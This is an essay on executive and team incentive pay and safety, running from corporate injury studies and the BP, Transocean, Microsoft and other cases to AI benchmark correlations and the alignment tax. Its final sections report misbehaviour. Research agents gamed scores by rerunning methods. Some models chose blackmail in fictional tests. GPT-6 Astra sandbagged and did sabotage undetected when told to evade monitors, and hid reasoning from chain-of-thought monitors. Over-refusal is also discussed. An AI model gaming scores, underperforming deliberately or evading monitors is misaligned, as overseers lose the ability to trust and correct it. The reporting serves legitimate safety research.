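Caskey and Ozel found that injuries were higher at companies that just met their earnings forecasts than at companies that comfortably beat them. A busy year could raise both earnings and injuries, but that alone doesn't easily explain this difference. Caskey and Ozel could not assign financial pressure at random, so companies that often just meet forecasts might differ from others in ways that also affect safety. Under-reporting is another problem, although if managers under pressure hide more injuries, the true increase would be larger than the estimate.

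The effect was weaker where neglecting safety was harder or more expensive. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that among companies that just met or beat forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4% lower where unions had more presence, and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees.

Analysts may also improve safety by watching companies closely. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. These companies were also more likely to include safety in the chief executive's pay contract. A company can benefit from being watched and still neglect safety in a year when it is about to miss a forecast. Similarly, a lab with a launch date to meet might neglect safety for a few weeks, and its yearly averages would hardly show it.

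### Stock options and independent boards

Someone who owns shares loses money whenever the price falls, but an option to buy shares can't be worth less than zero, so its owner can gain from large swings in the price. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* studied 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. Companies had more frequent and more serious workplace violations when their chief executives stood to gain more from volatile share prices. The average company paid only about $148,000 a year in penalties, which would hardly deter the head of a large company.

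The companies had chosen how to pay their chief executives, so the researchers also used a 2005 accounting rule. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020) explains that the rule required companies to count stock-based pay as an expense, which led them to grant fewer options. The rule was not introduced for safety reasons, so it helps separate the effect of options from the effect of a company's attitude to safety.

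*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* used the same rule but found that options for ordinary employees lead to fewer injuries, perhaps because they help companies keep staff and encourage colleagues to cooperate. If both studies are right, a company that cut everyone's options after 2005 would have had a more cautious chief executive and a less cooperative workforce. The first change would reduce injuries and the second would increase them, so a study of one has to account for the other.

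Studies disagree more directly about whether independent boards make workers safer. Reforms in the early 2000s made many American companies appoint more independent directors, who are not part of management. The 2022 conference paper found that injuries rose at companies whose boards became independent, and that these companies became less likely to include safety in executive pay. Other researchers also studied the effects of an American rule change, from 2003, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024). They concluded that independent boards made workers safer, as Legal Dive reported. In their view, independent directors depend on shareholders for their jobs and so are more willing to correct managers who spend too little on safety. The conference paper suggests that independent directors may instead demand higher short-term earnings.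 Because these results conflict, a lab can't assume that an independent board will protect safety.

### What safer workplaces cost

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) found evidence that some companies have cheap ways to improve safety that they haven't used and that don't require giving up output. They studied California, where the safety regulator chose some workplaces at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006, and compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no evidence of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the survival of the business.

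Random selection makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of executive pay, but it can't rule out a small loss of sales. If sales growth varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin of error with 409 workplaces in each group would be about four percentage points, so the study could easily miss a 2% loss. The result also concerns inspections rather than bonuses, and executives might respond to a bonus by improving the records instead of the workplace.

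*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* studied how American mines changed after a disaster elsewhere in their state made future accidents more expensive for them. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. Using standard estimates of the value of a life and the cost of an injury, the paper calculates that the lost productivity cost 2.51 times as much as the extra safety was worth.

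The two results can both be true. An inspector at an ordinary workplace may find a missing machine guard, which is cheap to replace. After a disaster, mines may slow production or add managers, which is expensive. A lab that has never looked carefully at its access controls might similarly gain a lot of safety while taking little time from capability work, but each further improvement would probably take more.

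### The pay and status of bank risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer, much like an AI lab's head of safety, may have to oppose profitable plans to prevent a rare disaster. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. Its components included whether the chief risk officer was one of the five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

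During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks that had scored higher on the index beforehand had a lower risk of extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns. Banks with higher scores also earned more relative to their assets over the whole period, so strong risk management had no obvious financial cost.

The main difficulty is that cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and avoid dangerous loans. In that case, a reckless bank would not become safer just by giving its risk officer a raise. The index also combined pay with features such as the experience of the board's risk committee, so it doesn't show how much pay alone mattered.

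### AI goals in executive pay

Few listed companies tie executives' pay to AI, and those companies mostly reward its use. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 of the proxy statements in which American listed companies disclosed executive pay to shareholders in 2026. Only 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in executive incentives, according to Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans*.

Of these, 12% (about seven companies) had an explicit AI metric. Another 60% included AI in broader goals for technology or efficiency, and 28% considered it when assessing individual executives. Most rewarded adoption, building skills and changes to the business, and only a few tied pay to financial results from AI. Haggerty warns that a metric based on deployment can reward executives for introducing tools that get little use.

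Some companies rewarded managing the risks of AI. One assessed an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and handling its risks, and a financial company included milestones for AI governance as well as for adoption and deployment. An industrial company, by contrast, replaced the ESG component of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption worth about 5%. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that a new non-financial goal tends to displace another one.

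The count is a poor guide to pay at frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies when the companies in the review filed these proxy statements, and most of those companies use AI rather than develop it. Proxy statements also cover only the most senior executives, so even a listed lab could reward its researchers for benchmark scores without mentioning it there.

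## Company cases from BP to Microsoft

Official investigations and company filings can show exactly what a bonus plan rewarded, which averages across hundreds of companies can't. However, this detail is mostly available for companies where something had already gone badly wrong.

### Injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, partly because a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, formed a cloud of vapour and caught fire.

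The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found in its 2007 report that "cost leadership" determined half of the refinery's bonus, while safety determined 10%. The measure of safety was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked (roughly 100 people working for a year).

Most recordable injuries are slips, falls, strains and cuts. A refinery with 2,000 workers and a rate of 1 per 100 workers has about 20 of them a year. Suppose that poor maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. In 99 years out of 100 there is still no explosion, so the injury rate hardly moves and the managers collect their safety bonus. If they also persuade people to wear gloves and hold handrails, the rate falls and the bonus rises, even though the refinery has become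 more dangerous.

The Board concluded that the refinery's low injury rate had given a false picture of how well it controlled the risk of fires and explosions. A separate panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, reached the same conclusion about BP's American refineries.

The vent stack that released the liquid in 2005 had released flammable vapour at least eight times in the previous decade, and operators had often let the level in the tower get too high during earlier restarts. Managers would have learned more about the danger by counting these events than by counting injuries such as cut hands, though a bonus for a low count would also have given staff a reason not to report them.

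The low weight on safety probably mattered too, since maintenance spending counted against the half of the bonus that rewarded low costs. But if BP had raised the weight on safety from 10% to 50% and kept the same measure, managers would have had a stronger reason to prevent falls and hardly any more reason to replace a faulty level gauge. An AI lab could make the same mistake by scoring safety on how often its model refuses ordinary harmful requests. Failures to refuse are common enough to count, but their number may be a poor indicator of whether the model would evade its operators' control.

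### Transocean's best year for safety

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 while working for BP. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The following spring, the company told shareholders that, despite the deaths, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history. It based this on the rate of recorded incidents and on a measure of how severe those incidents could have been. Safety made up a quarter of the executives' annual bonus, and they received about two thirds of the maximum for that portion.

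This could happen because the injury rate counts a death as one more case. Suppose a company has 18,000 employees, each working 2,000 hours a year, and its rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8. It then records 144 injuries instead of 162. Nine more cases from a single explosion bring the total to 153 and the rate to 0.85, still below 0.9. The rate also does not reflect the oil that flowed into the Gulf for almost three months.

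After public criticism, Transocean apologised for its wording, and its senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The board could have prevented the episode by using its own judgment, as it had a year earlier when it withheld executives' bonuses after four employees died in separate accidents.

In *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen examined bonuses at companies whose work carries a risk of major accidents. They argued that these companies usually reward low injury rates, which are a poor measure of that risk. They also argued that long-term pay based on shareholder returns tends to outweigh the safety incentive in the annual bonus. They still thought a bonus can direct managers' attention to major hazards if it rewards specific work to control them, such as repairing critical equipment on time.

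### Companies with the same bonuses and no disaster

BP and Transocean are well known because of their disasters, which makes it hard to tell whether their bonuses contributed. Suppose four out of five companies in dangerous industries reward low injury rates, and these rewards have no effect on explosions. Investigators would then still find such a bonus plan at about four out of five companies that have an explosion. Finding out whether the bonuses matter would require knowing how often explosions happen at companies with other plans.

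Investigators also know that an accident happened. They look for signs of pressure to cut costs and usually find them, but they might find just as many at a refinery that never exploded.

A single case can prove that something is possible. Transocean paid a safety bonus for the year of its worst disaster without anyone falsifying a number, and the Texas City refinery had a low injury rate while at serious risk of an explosion. Neither case shows how common such failures are or how many lives a better bonus plan would have saved.

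The same problem affects companies that redesign their bonuses after a disaster. If a company has a 2% chance of a disaster each year, it has a 90% chance of getting through the next five years without one, even if the new bonus plan has no effect.

### More weight for safety in California and at Boeing

In 2018 a power line belonging to the Californian utility PG&E started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The following year California passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created a fund to help utilities pay for wildfire damage. To get the law's full protection, a utility needs a safety certificate, which requires an executive pay structure that prioritizes safety and uses measurable, enforceable goals. The law suggests that a utility could give safety a weight of 100% in incentive pay and add a gate that cancels all of that pay if the utility causes a catastrophic wildfire in which someone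 dies.

PG&E based more than half of its annual executive bonus on safety, but its equipment later started the Zogg Fire in 2020, which killed four people, and the Dixie Fire in 2021, which burned nearly a million acres. From 2021 the company adjusted many lines to cut the power within a tenth of a second if a branch touched them. In 2022 it reported about two thirds fewer fires from its equipment in the most dangerous areas than in an average year from 2018 to 2020. The change also made the lines less reliable, and customers had more sudden blackouts.

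It is unclear how much executive pay contributed to that decision. PG&E had been through bankruptcy and had pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter, and regulators were supervising it closely, so it might well have changed the settings whatever its bonus plan.

Boeing changed its bonuses in March 2024, two months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. Financial results had determined 75% of employees' annual bonuses. After the change, safety and quality determined 60% of the bonus in the division that makes airliners. The other divisions kept the 75% weight on financial results but based the rest on safety and quality. Employees also had to complete product safety training before they could receive any bonus, but this gate is easy to pass and measures an activity rather than a safety outcome.

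Boeing can measure quality more usefully than BP measured safety. In the plan it gave its regulator that May, Boeing proposed tracking hours of rework and the number of unfinished jobs that move along the production line with an aircraft. Both are common enough to count every month. They are also closely related to what went wrong, since workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the bolts. But the regulator had also capped 737 MAX production, and a strike stopped most of it that autumn, so later improvements can't be credited to the bonuses.

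In 2019, Facebook told employees that their bonuses would depend partly on the company's progress on major social issues, such as harmful content and privacy. There was no agreed measure of such progress, whereas the company measured users' engagement every day. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who leaked internal documents, told the US Senate in 2021 that employees' bonuses still depended on an engagement measure called "meaningful social interactions". She said this made it harder to adopt changes that would have reduced the spread of harmful posts.

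### Microsoft's one-third rule

Microsoft resembles an AI lab more than these other companies do. It develops software, its staff want to release new features, and its worst failures come from deliberate attacks. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of American officials through a Microsoft service, and Russian hackers later got into the accounts of Microsoft's leaders. A government review board called the company's security culture "inadequate", according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts*.

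In May 2024 Microsoft announced that its senior leaders' pay would depend partly on progress towards security goals (Bell, *Security above all else*). The company's president gave the details in testimony to Congress in June (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). From 1 July, one third of the "individual performance element" of the bonus for each of the 16 members of the senior leadership team would depend only on cybersecurity. An outside party would give the board an independent assessment of the company's progress.

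Security determines a third of one part of the executives' cash bonus, and the bonus is only part of their pay. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) shows how the rule worked for the chief executive, Satya Nadella, in the fiscal year from July 2024 to June 2025. Financial results determined 70% of his cash bonus, and the board's assessment of his performance determined the other 30%. The board divided that 30% equally between security, culture, and a category for products, customers and other stakeholders, so security counted for 10% of the bonus.

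Nadella's target bonus was three times his salary of $2.5 million, or $7.5 million. The board gave him 140% for security out of a possible 200%, so security earned him

10% × 140% × $7.5 million = $1.05 million

His total pay was about $96.5 million, according to Schütte, in *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*. Security therefore accounted for about 1.1% of it.

The actual total depends on share prices and accounting rules, so the target amounts give a clearer view of what Microsoft meant to reward.

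| What determined the pay | Target amount | Share of target pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (salary) | $2.5 million | 4.2% |
| Company revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 8.8% |
| Security | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Culture | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Growth in revenue from the Azure cloud service | $17.5 million | 29.2% |
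| Growth in other cloud revenue | $17.5 million | 29.2% |
| Growth in revenue from other consumer services | $7.5 million | 12.5% |
| Growth in revenue from Xbox content and services | $7.5 million | 12.5% |

At target performance, growth in Xbox revenue was worth ten times as much to Nadella as security. The shares in the last four rows also depended on how Microsoft's stock performed against other large companies over three years. If the stock moved from the middle of the ranking to the top fifth, a $50 million award would become $75 million. Raising his security score from zero to the maximum would earn him at most $1.5 million more.

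The rule affects other executives more, because the assessment of their performance determines half of their cash bonus. If security is a third of that assessment, it determines a sixth of the bonus. For the finance chief, Amy Hood, that is about $417,000, or 1.8% of her $23 million target pay.

These proportions leave out the effect of a breach on the value of stock that executives already own. Microsoft requires its chief executive to own at least $37.5 million of stock, or 15 times his salary. A breach that lowered the share price by 3% would cost someone with that minimum about $1.1 million, slightly more than Nadella's whole security bonus. But owning stock only gives executives a reason to prevent breaches that investors notice and care about.

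Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). If security kept the same weight and the board gave the same score, it again earned him $1.05 million, about 1.2% of the total. The article also cites a report that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his cash bonus. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* puts that bonus at $10.3 million, up from about $9.6 million the year before, so if the report is right, the bonus would have risen further without the Xbox decline.

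### A larger penalty without a formula

For the year to June 2024, before the rule took effect, Microsoft's results entitled Nadella to a cash bonus of $10.66 million. He asked the board to reduce it because of his responsibility for security, and the board paid him $5.2 million (Pringle, 2024, *Satya Nadella asked Microsoft to reduce his pay*). The cut of about $5.5 million was more than three times the $1.5 million that the new formula put at stake a year later.

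Even so, his total pay rose from $48.5 million to more than $79 million that year, mostly because of stock awards. The large part of his bonus that he gave up was only about 6% of the total pay he would otherwise have received.

A pay cut is a weak incentive if it depends on the executive volunteering for it. Smith pointed out that the board can also reduce pay at its own discretion, but Transocean's board had the same power after the Deepwater Horizon disaster and still paid the safety bonus. A rule written in advance, such as one that cuts executives' bonuses by half after a serious breach, would not depend on anyone's willingness to act. But it would give executives a reason to argue that a breach wasn't serious.

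### What Microsoft's security score measures

Most of the goals that Bell listed for Microsoft concern precautions; the company did not choose a count of breaches as its main measure. Many require complete coverage, such as protecting all user accounts with a login method that resists phishing, keeping all security logs for at least two years, and having an inventory of all the software the company uses to run its products. A few concern speed, such as the time it takes to fix a serious flaw.

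These goals avoid BP's mistake in one respect, because they concern the weaknesses that attackers use. A stolen login can lead to a major breach in a way that a sprained ankle doesn't lead to an explosion. Managers can also check coverage without waiting for an attack. But 99% coverage may protect much less than it suggests if attackers can find the remaining 1%, which would be 10,000 accounts out of a million.

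Rewarding executives for having no breaches would create a different problem. An adviser at the consulting firm EY told HR Brew that a company might pay executives for a year with no incidents and then discover that it had been attacked. IBM estimates that companies take more than 200 days on average to detect and contain a breach. If a breach took that long and began after mid-December, it would still be unresolved when Microsoft's fiscal year ended on 30 June.

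Outsiders can't easily judge whether the score of 140% was deserved. Microsoft published a threshold, a target and a maximum alongside the results for revenue and operating income, but for security it published a list of achievements, including progress in all six areas of its security programme, a new scheme to help European governments, and support for more than 700 rural hospitals. The list describes activity, and helping hospitals, however worthwhile, doesn't make Microsoft's own systems harder to break into.

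The list also credits Nadella with committing the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. Smith had given Congress the same figure in June 2024, before the year being scored began. So at least part of the score seems to have been for a decision that the new bonus rule can't have prompted, unless executives anticipated it.

Security was still the lowest of Nadella's three scores, below 155% for culture and 160% for products and customers. If the board had also given him 155% for security, he would have earned another $112,500. For the other top executives, Microsoft published only a combined score, so shareholders can't see whether any of them did badly on security.

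### Security in every employee's review

The rule for ordinary employees is broader and less precise. Since July 2024 they have had to discuss their security work with their managers in twice-yearly reviews, and managers consider it when setting bonuses, according to Smith. He did not give it a fixed weight. Managers can therefore make security count for a lot or accept a sentence or two about it, depending on how much they care. At the bank that Ittner and colleagues studied, supervisors with this kind of freedom gave more weight to financial results.

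Nadella also told staff that if they had to choose between security and another priority, such as releasing a new feature, they should "do security". This resembles a requirement to meet first more than a factor to balance against others. It could help a team torn between the two, as long as the team expects its manager to accept the delay.

One early example of such a decision came in June 2024, when Microsoft changed its Recall feature, which regularly saves images of the user's screen, after researchers warned that attackers could steal the images. Smith presented the change as a result of the company's new approach. The change came before the new pay rule took effect, so criticism and instructions from the company's leaders may have been enough to prompt it.

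Microsoft's Azure division has since strengthened rewards for ordinary employees. In November 2026 it said it would give extra stock to those with the highest ratings, while those with low ratings would have formal discussions with their managers, according to Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model*. The effect on security depends on whether managers give high ratings mainly for new products or also lower ratings for insecure work.

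Microsoft has also used methods other than pay. It added 1,600 security engineers in the year to June 2024 and planned another 800 positions for the following year. It also appointed a deputy to the chief security officer in each product group. According to Rediff, it excluded security staff when it offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees in 2026. These decisions may have mattered more than a bonus worth about 1% of the chief executive's pay, because full-time security engineers don't have to take hours from product development.

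### Breaches after the change

Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports significant progress on its security programme. In April 2025 the company said that 92% of its employees' main work accounts used logins that resist phishing. Such logins are a real precaution, but Microsoft now ties executive pay to measures of this kind, so independent evidence would be more convincing.

In July 2025, a week after the first fiscal year under the new rule ended, hackers began exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. They broke into the servers of more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft had issued an incomplete fix early that month. It linked some of the attacks to groups backed by the Chinese state.

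The attack also shows how hard it is to decide which year's bonus a breach should affect. Researchers demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, the company released the faulty fix in July, and the code was older than both. The flaw affected copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers, while much of Microsoft's security programme concerned its own cloud and internal systems. An executive could have met every goal for those systems without having any influence on this attack.

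The attack does not show that the pay rule failed, either. Microsoft might have suffered more breaches without it, and there is no similar company without the rule to compare it with. The number of attacks also changes from year to year. Smith said attackers had targeted the company's network more than 80 million times in the 18 months covering the Chinese and Russian breaches.

A count of major breaches can't show within a few years whether Microsoft's security has improved. If the company averaged two every 18 months, it would have about a 41% chance of suffering one or none in the next 18 months, even if its security stayed the same.

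## Whether safety scores of AI models rise or fall with capability

A larger training run can raise or lower an AI model's score on a safety test even if nobody has worked on safety. This makes capability and safety harder to reward separately than Xbox revenue and account security at Microsoft, where growth in Xbox revenue does nothing to protect accounts from phishing.

### One capability score from many benchmarks

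In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most between models. That sum accounted for 71% of the variation among the models, so they used it as each model's capability score.

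For each safety benchmark, the table shows the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A positive figure means that more capable models tended to do better on safety.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
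| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's restrictions | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

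The capability score accounts for 71% of the variation in capability benchmark results, so a typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about 0.84 with it. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are nearly as high. With only 26 models, a correlation of 0.3 in either direction could easily be due to chance.

Whether a safety score rises with capability can depend as much on how researchers score the test as on what it tests. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in chat models, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also depends on accuracy itself. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that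 does the same at 90%, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better).

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x22B, are now several generations old, so the individual figures are mainly of historical interest.

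### When a safety bonus rewards capability

Suppose a lab bases 60% of a team's bonus on a capability benchmark and 40% on a safety benchmark. In the two-task model with *k* = 0.5, safety effort increases only if more than a third of the reward is for safety, so 40% looks like enough.

If each unit of capability work also raises the safety benchmark by 0.8 units, it earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, while a unit of safety work still earns 0.4. Safety work's real share of the reward is then only 30%. The team does 0.08 units less safety work than it would on a flat salary, instead of 0.13 units more.

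A safety metric that falls as capability rises gives a team less reason to do capability work. If each unit of that work lowered the safety score by 0.8 units, the team would earn only 0.28 for it.

The 0.8 in this example is a slope, or how much the safety score changes with capability. A correlation doesn't give the slope. A safety score that rose by a hundredth of a point with every capability gain could correlate perfectly with capability and still have little effect on bonuses.

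A lab could avoid the problem by rewarding only the difference between a model's safety score and the score expected of a model that capable. But estimating that expected score takes many comparable models, and a lab has few. The lab could also compare one model before and after the safety work. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers easily drop rules of this kind once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer measures that exclude capability by design, such as calibration error.

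### Newer comparisons of models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Scores on benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability. Benchmarks of bias and ethics were also more closely related to capability than to each other. The main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

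In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might say John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

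Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too. A lab that rewarded a team only for refusals could therefore get a model that turns down reasonable questions.

*PropensityBench* (2025) finds little connection between capability and safety, reporting a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to behave safely. By contrast, the three safest of 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) were all reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That study attributes their safety to reasoning, but their developers may also have put more work into safety.

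Small samples have misled researchers about these relationships. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for AI agents on models released in 2024 and 2025. In a sample of seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

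The same study found that more knowledgeable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation with safety shrank to −0.16, though the data are still compatible with −0.44. Among models from the same developer, the correlation with safety averaged −0.14. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety by developer, so a developer's practices may affect safety more than its models' capability does.

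A single safety score is also a poor guide to other kinds of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the safety benchmarks that didn't correlate with capability also correlated little with each other. The exceptions were three jailbreak tests.

None of these correlations measures the effect of additional safety work. Suppose that greater capability would make each new model fail 30% more often than the last, but safety work prevents 20% of the new model's failures. The failure rate then rises by 4% with each release (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), so safety appears to get worse as capability improves, even though the safety work is effective. If the labs with the most capable models also spend the most on safety, safety could instead appear to improve with capability because of that spending.

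### The alignment tax

Researchers can measure the effect of safety training more directly by testing the same model before and after it. Any fall in the model's capability score is part of the alignment tax, which some papers call the "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

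*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes early work by Lin and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, reduced this decline better than the other methods they tried. The training also made models more helpful, so it could raise capability in one sense while lowering it in another.

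In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability reasoning models lose through safety training. They took s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. In one set of examples the model thought at length before refusing, and in the other it refused after a short, fixed thought.

| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
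|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on long-thought refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on short-thought refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model far more likely to give harmful answers, and safety training made it reason less well. Training on short refusals left it worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training, perhaps because it learned to stop reasoning early.

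The loss of accuracy from training on refusals with long reasoning is less certain. The accuracy figure is an equally weighted average of three tests, and one of them, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions. The model got three fewer of these right, which accounts for nearly half of the fall in the average. An earlier study of the same kind of training data reported gains on some reasoning tests.

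The tax also varied between models. After training on the long-thought refusals, a DeepSeek model lost only one percentage point on a science test, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

These differences suggest that the tax depends mainly on how developers do the safety training. Several newer methods try to lower it. During safety training, one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects moderately difficult training examples and uses rewards that a program can check, aiming to make a model safer without reducing its general capability.

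The tax, meaning the benchmark performance a model loses through safety training, matters for bonuses because one team may take the loss while another gets the credit. A team whose bonus depends on the finished model's benchmark score has a reason to resist another team's safety training, even when the lab as a whole would gain from it. A lab could instead credit the capability team with the score before safety training, but then that team would have no reason to help reduce the tax.

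### Automated alignment research

More capable models may also make safety work cheaper. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described work from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, testing training methods on a small model and sharing their results.

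The scoring combined two features of pay schemes. Each agent tried to raise the geometric mean of its gains on three to five safety benchmarks. Like the product formula, this gives no credit to a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved. The evaluator also used capability as a gate, rejecting any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

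Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods its AI agents found reduced all ten alignment problems, including on safety benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

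Anthropic reports in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so every method passed the gate, which could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the training had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all show a fall only about once in a thousand times. These comparisons were not fully independent, because some used the same starting model, but the pattern still suggests an alignment tax.

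Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Retries weaken a gate for human teams in the same way. A monitor that read the agents' work flagged these cases, and it may have missed others.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. Claude Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ more in real use.

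An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150. Progress in capability therefore makes some safety work cheaper, and to that extent capability and safety are complements. But if agents speed up capability research just as much, safety work doesn't become cheaper relative to capability work. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their method needs a benchmark for each problem, so it can't yet help with failures that nobody has learned to measure.

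### GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other AI models to check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about what the model did wrong.

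When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some ways but less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better at resisting jailbreaks and staying within its authorised tasks. It also refused fewer harmless requests while handling unsafe ones better, so the trade-off between the two isn't fixed. But when testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

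Forkast reports that a measure of Astra's control over its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. This capability gain makes monitoring harder, because a model with more control can leave out what a monitor is looking for. Forkast also attributes the difficulty to a new architecture that repeats some of the model's internal processing without writing it down. The safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) were less sure that the architecture had made Astra itself harder to monitor. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

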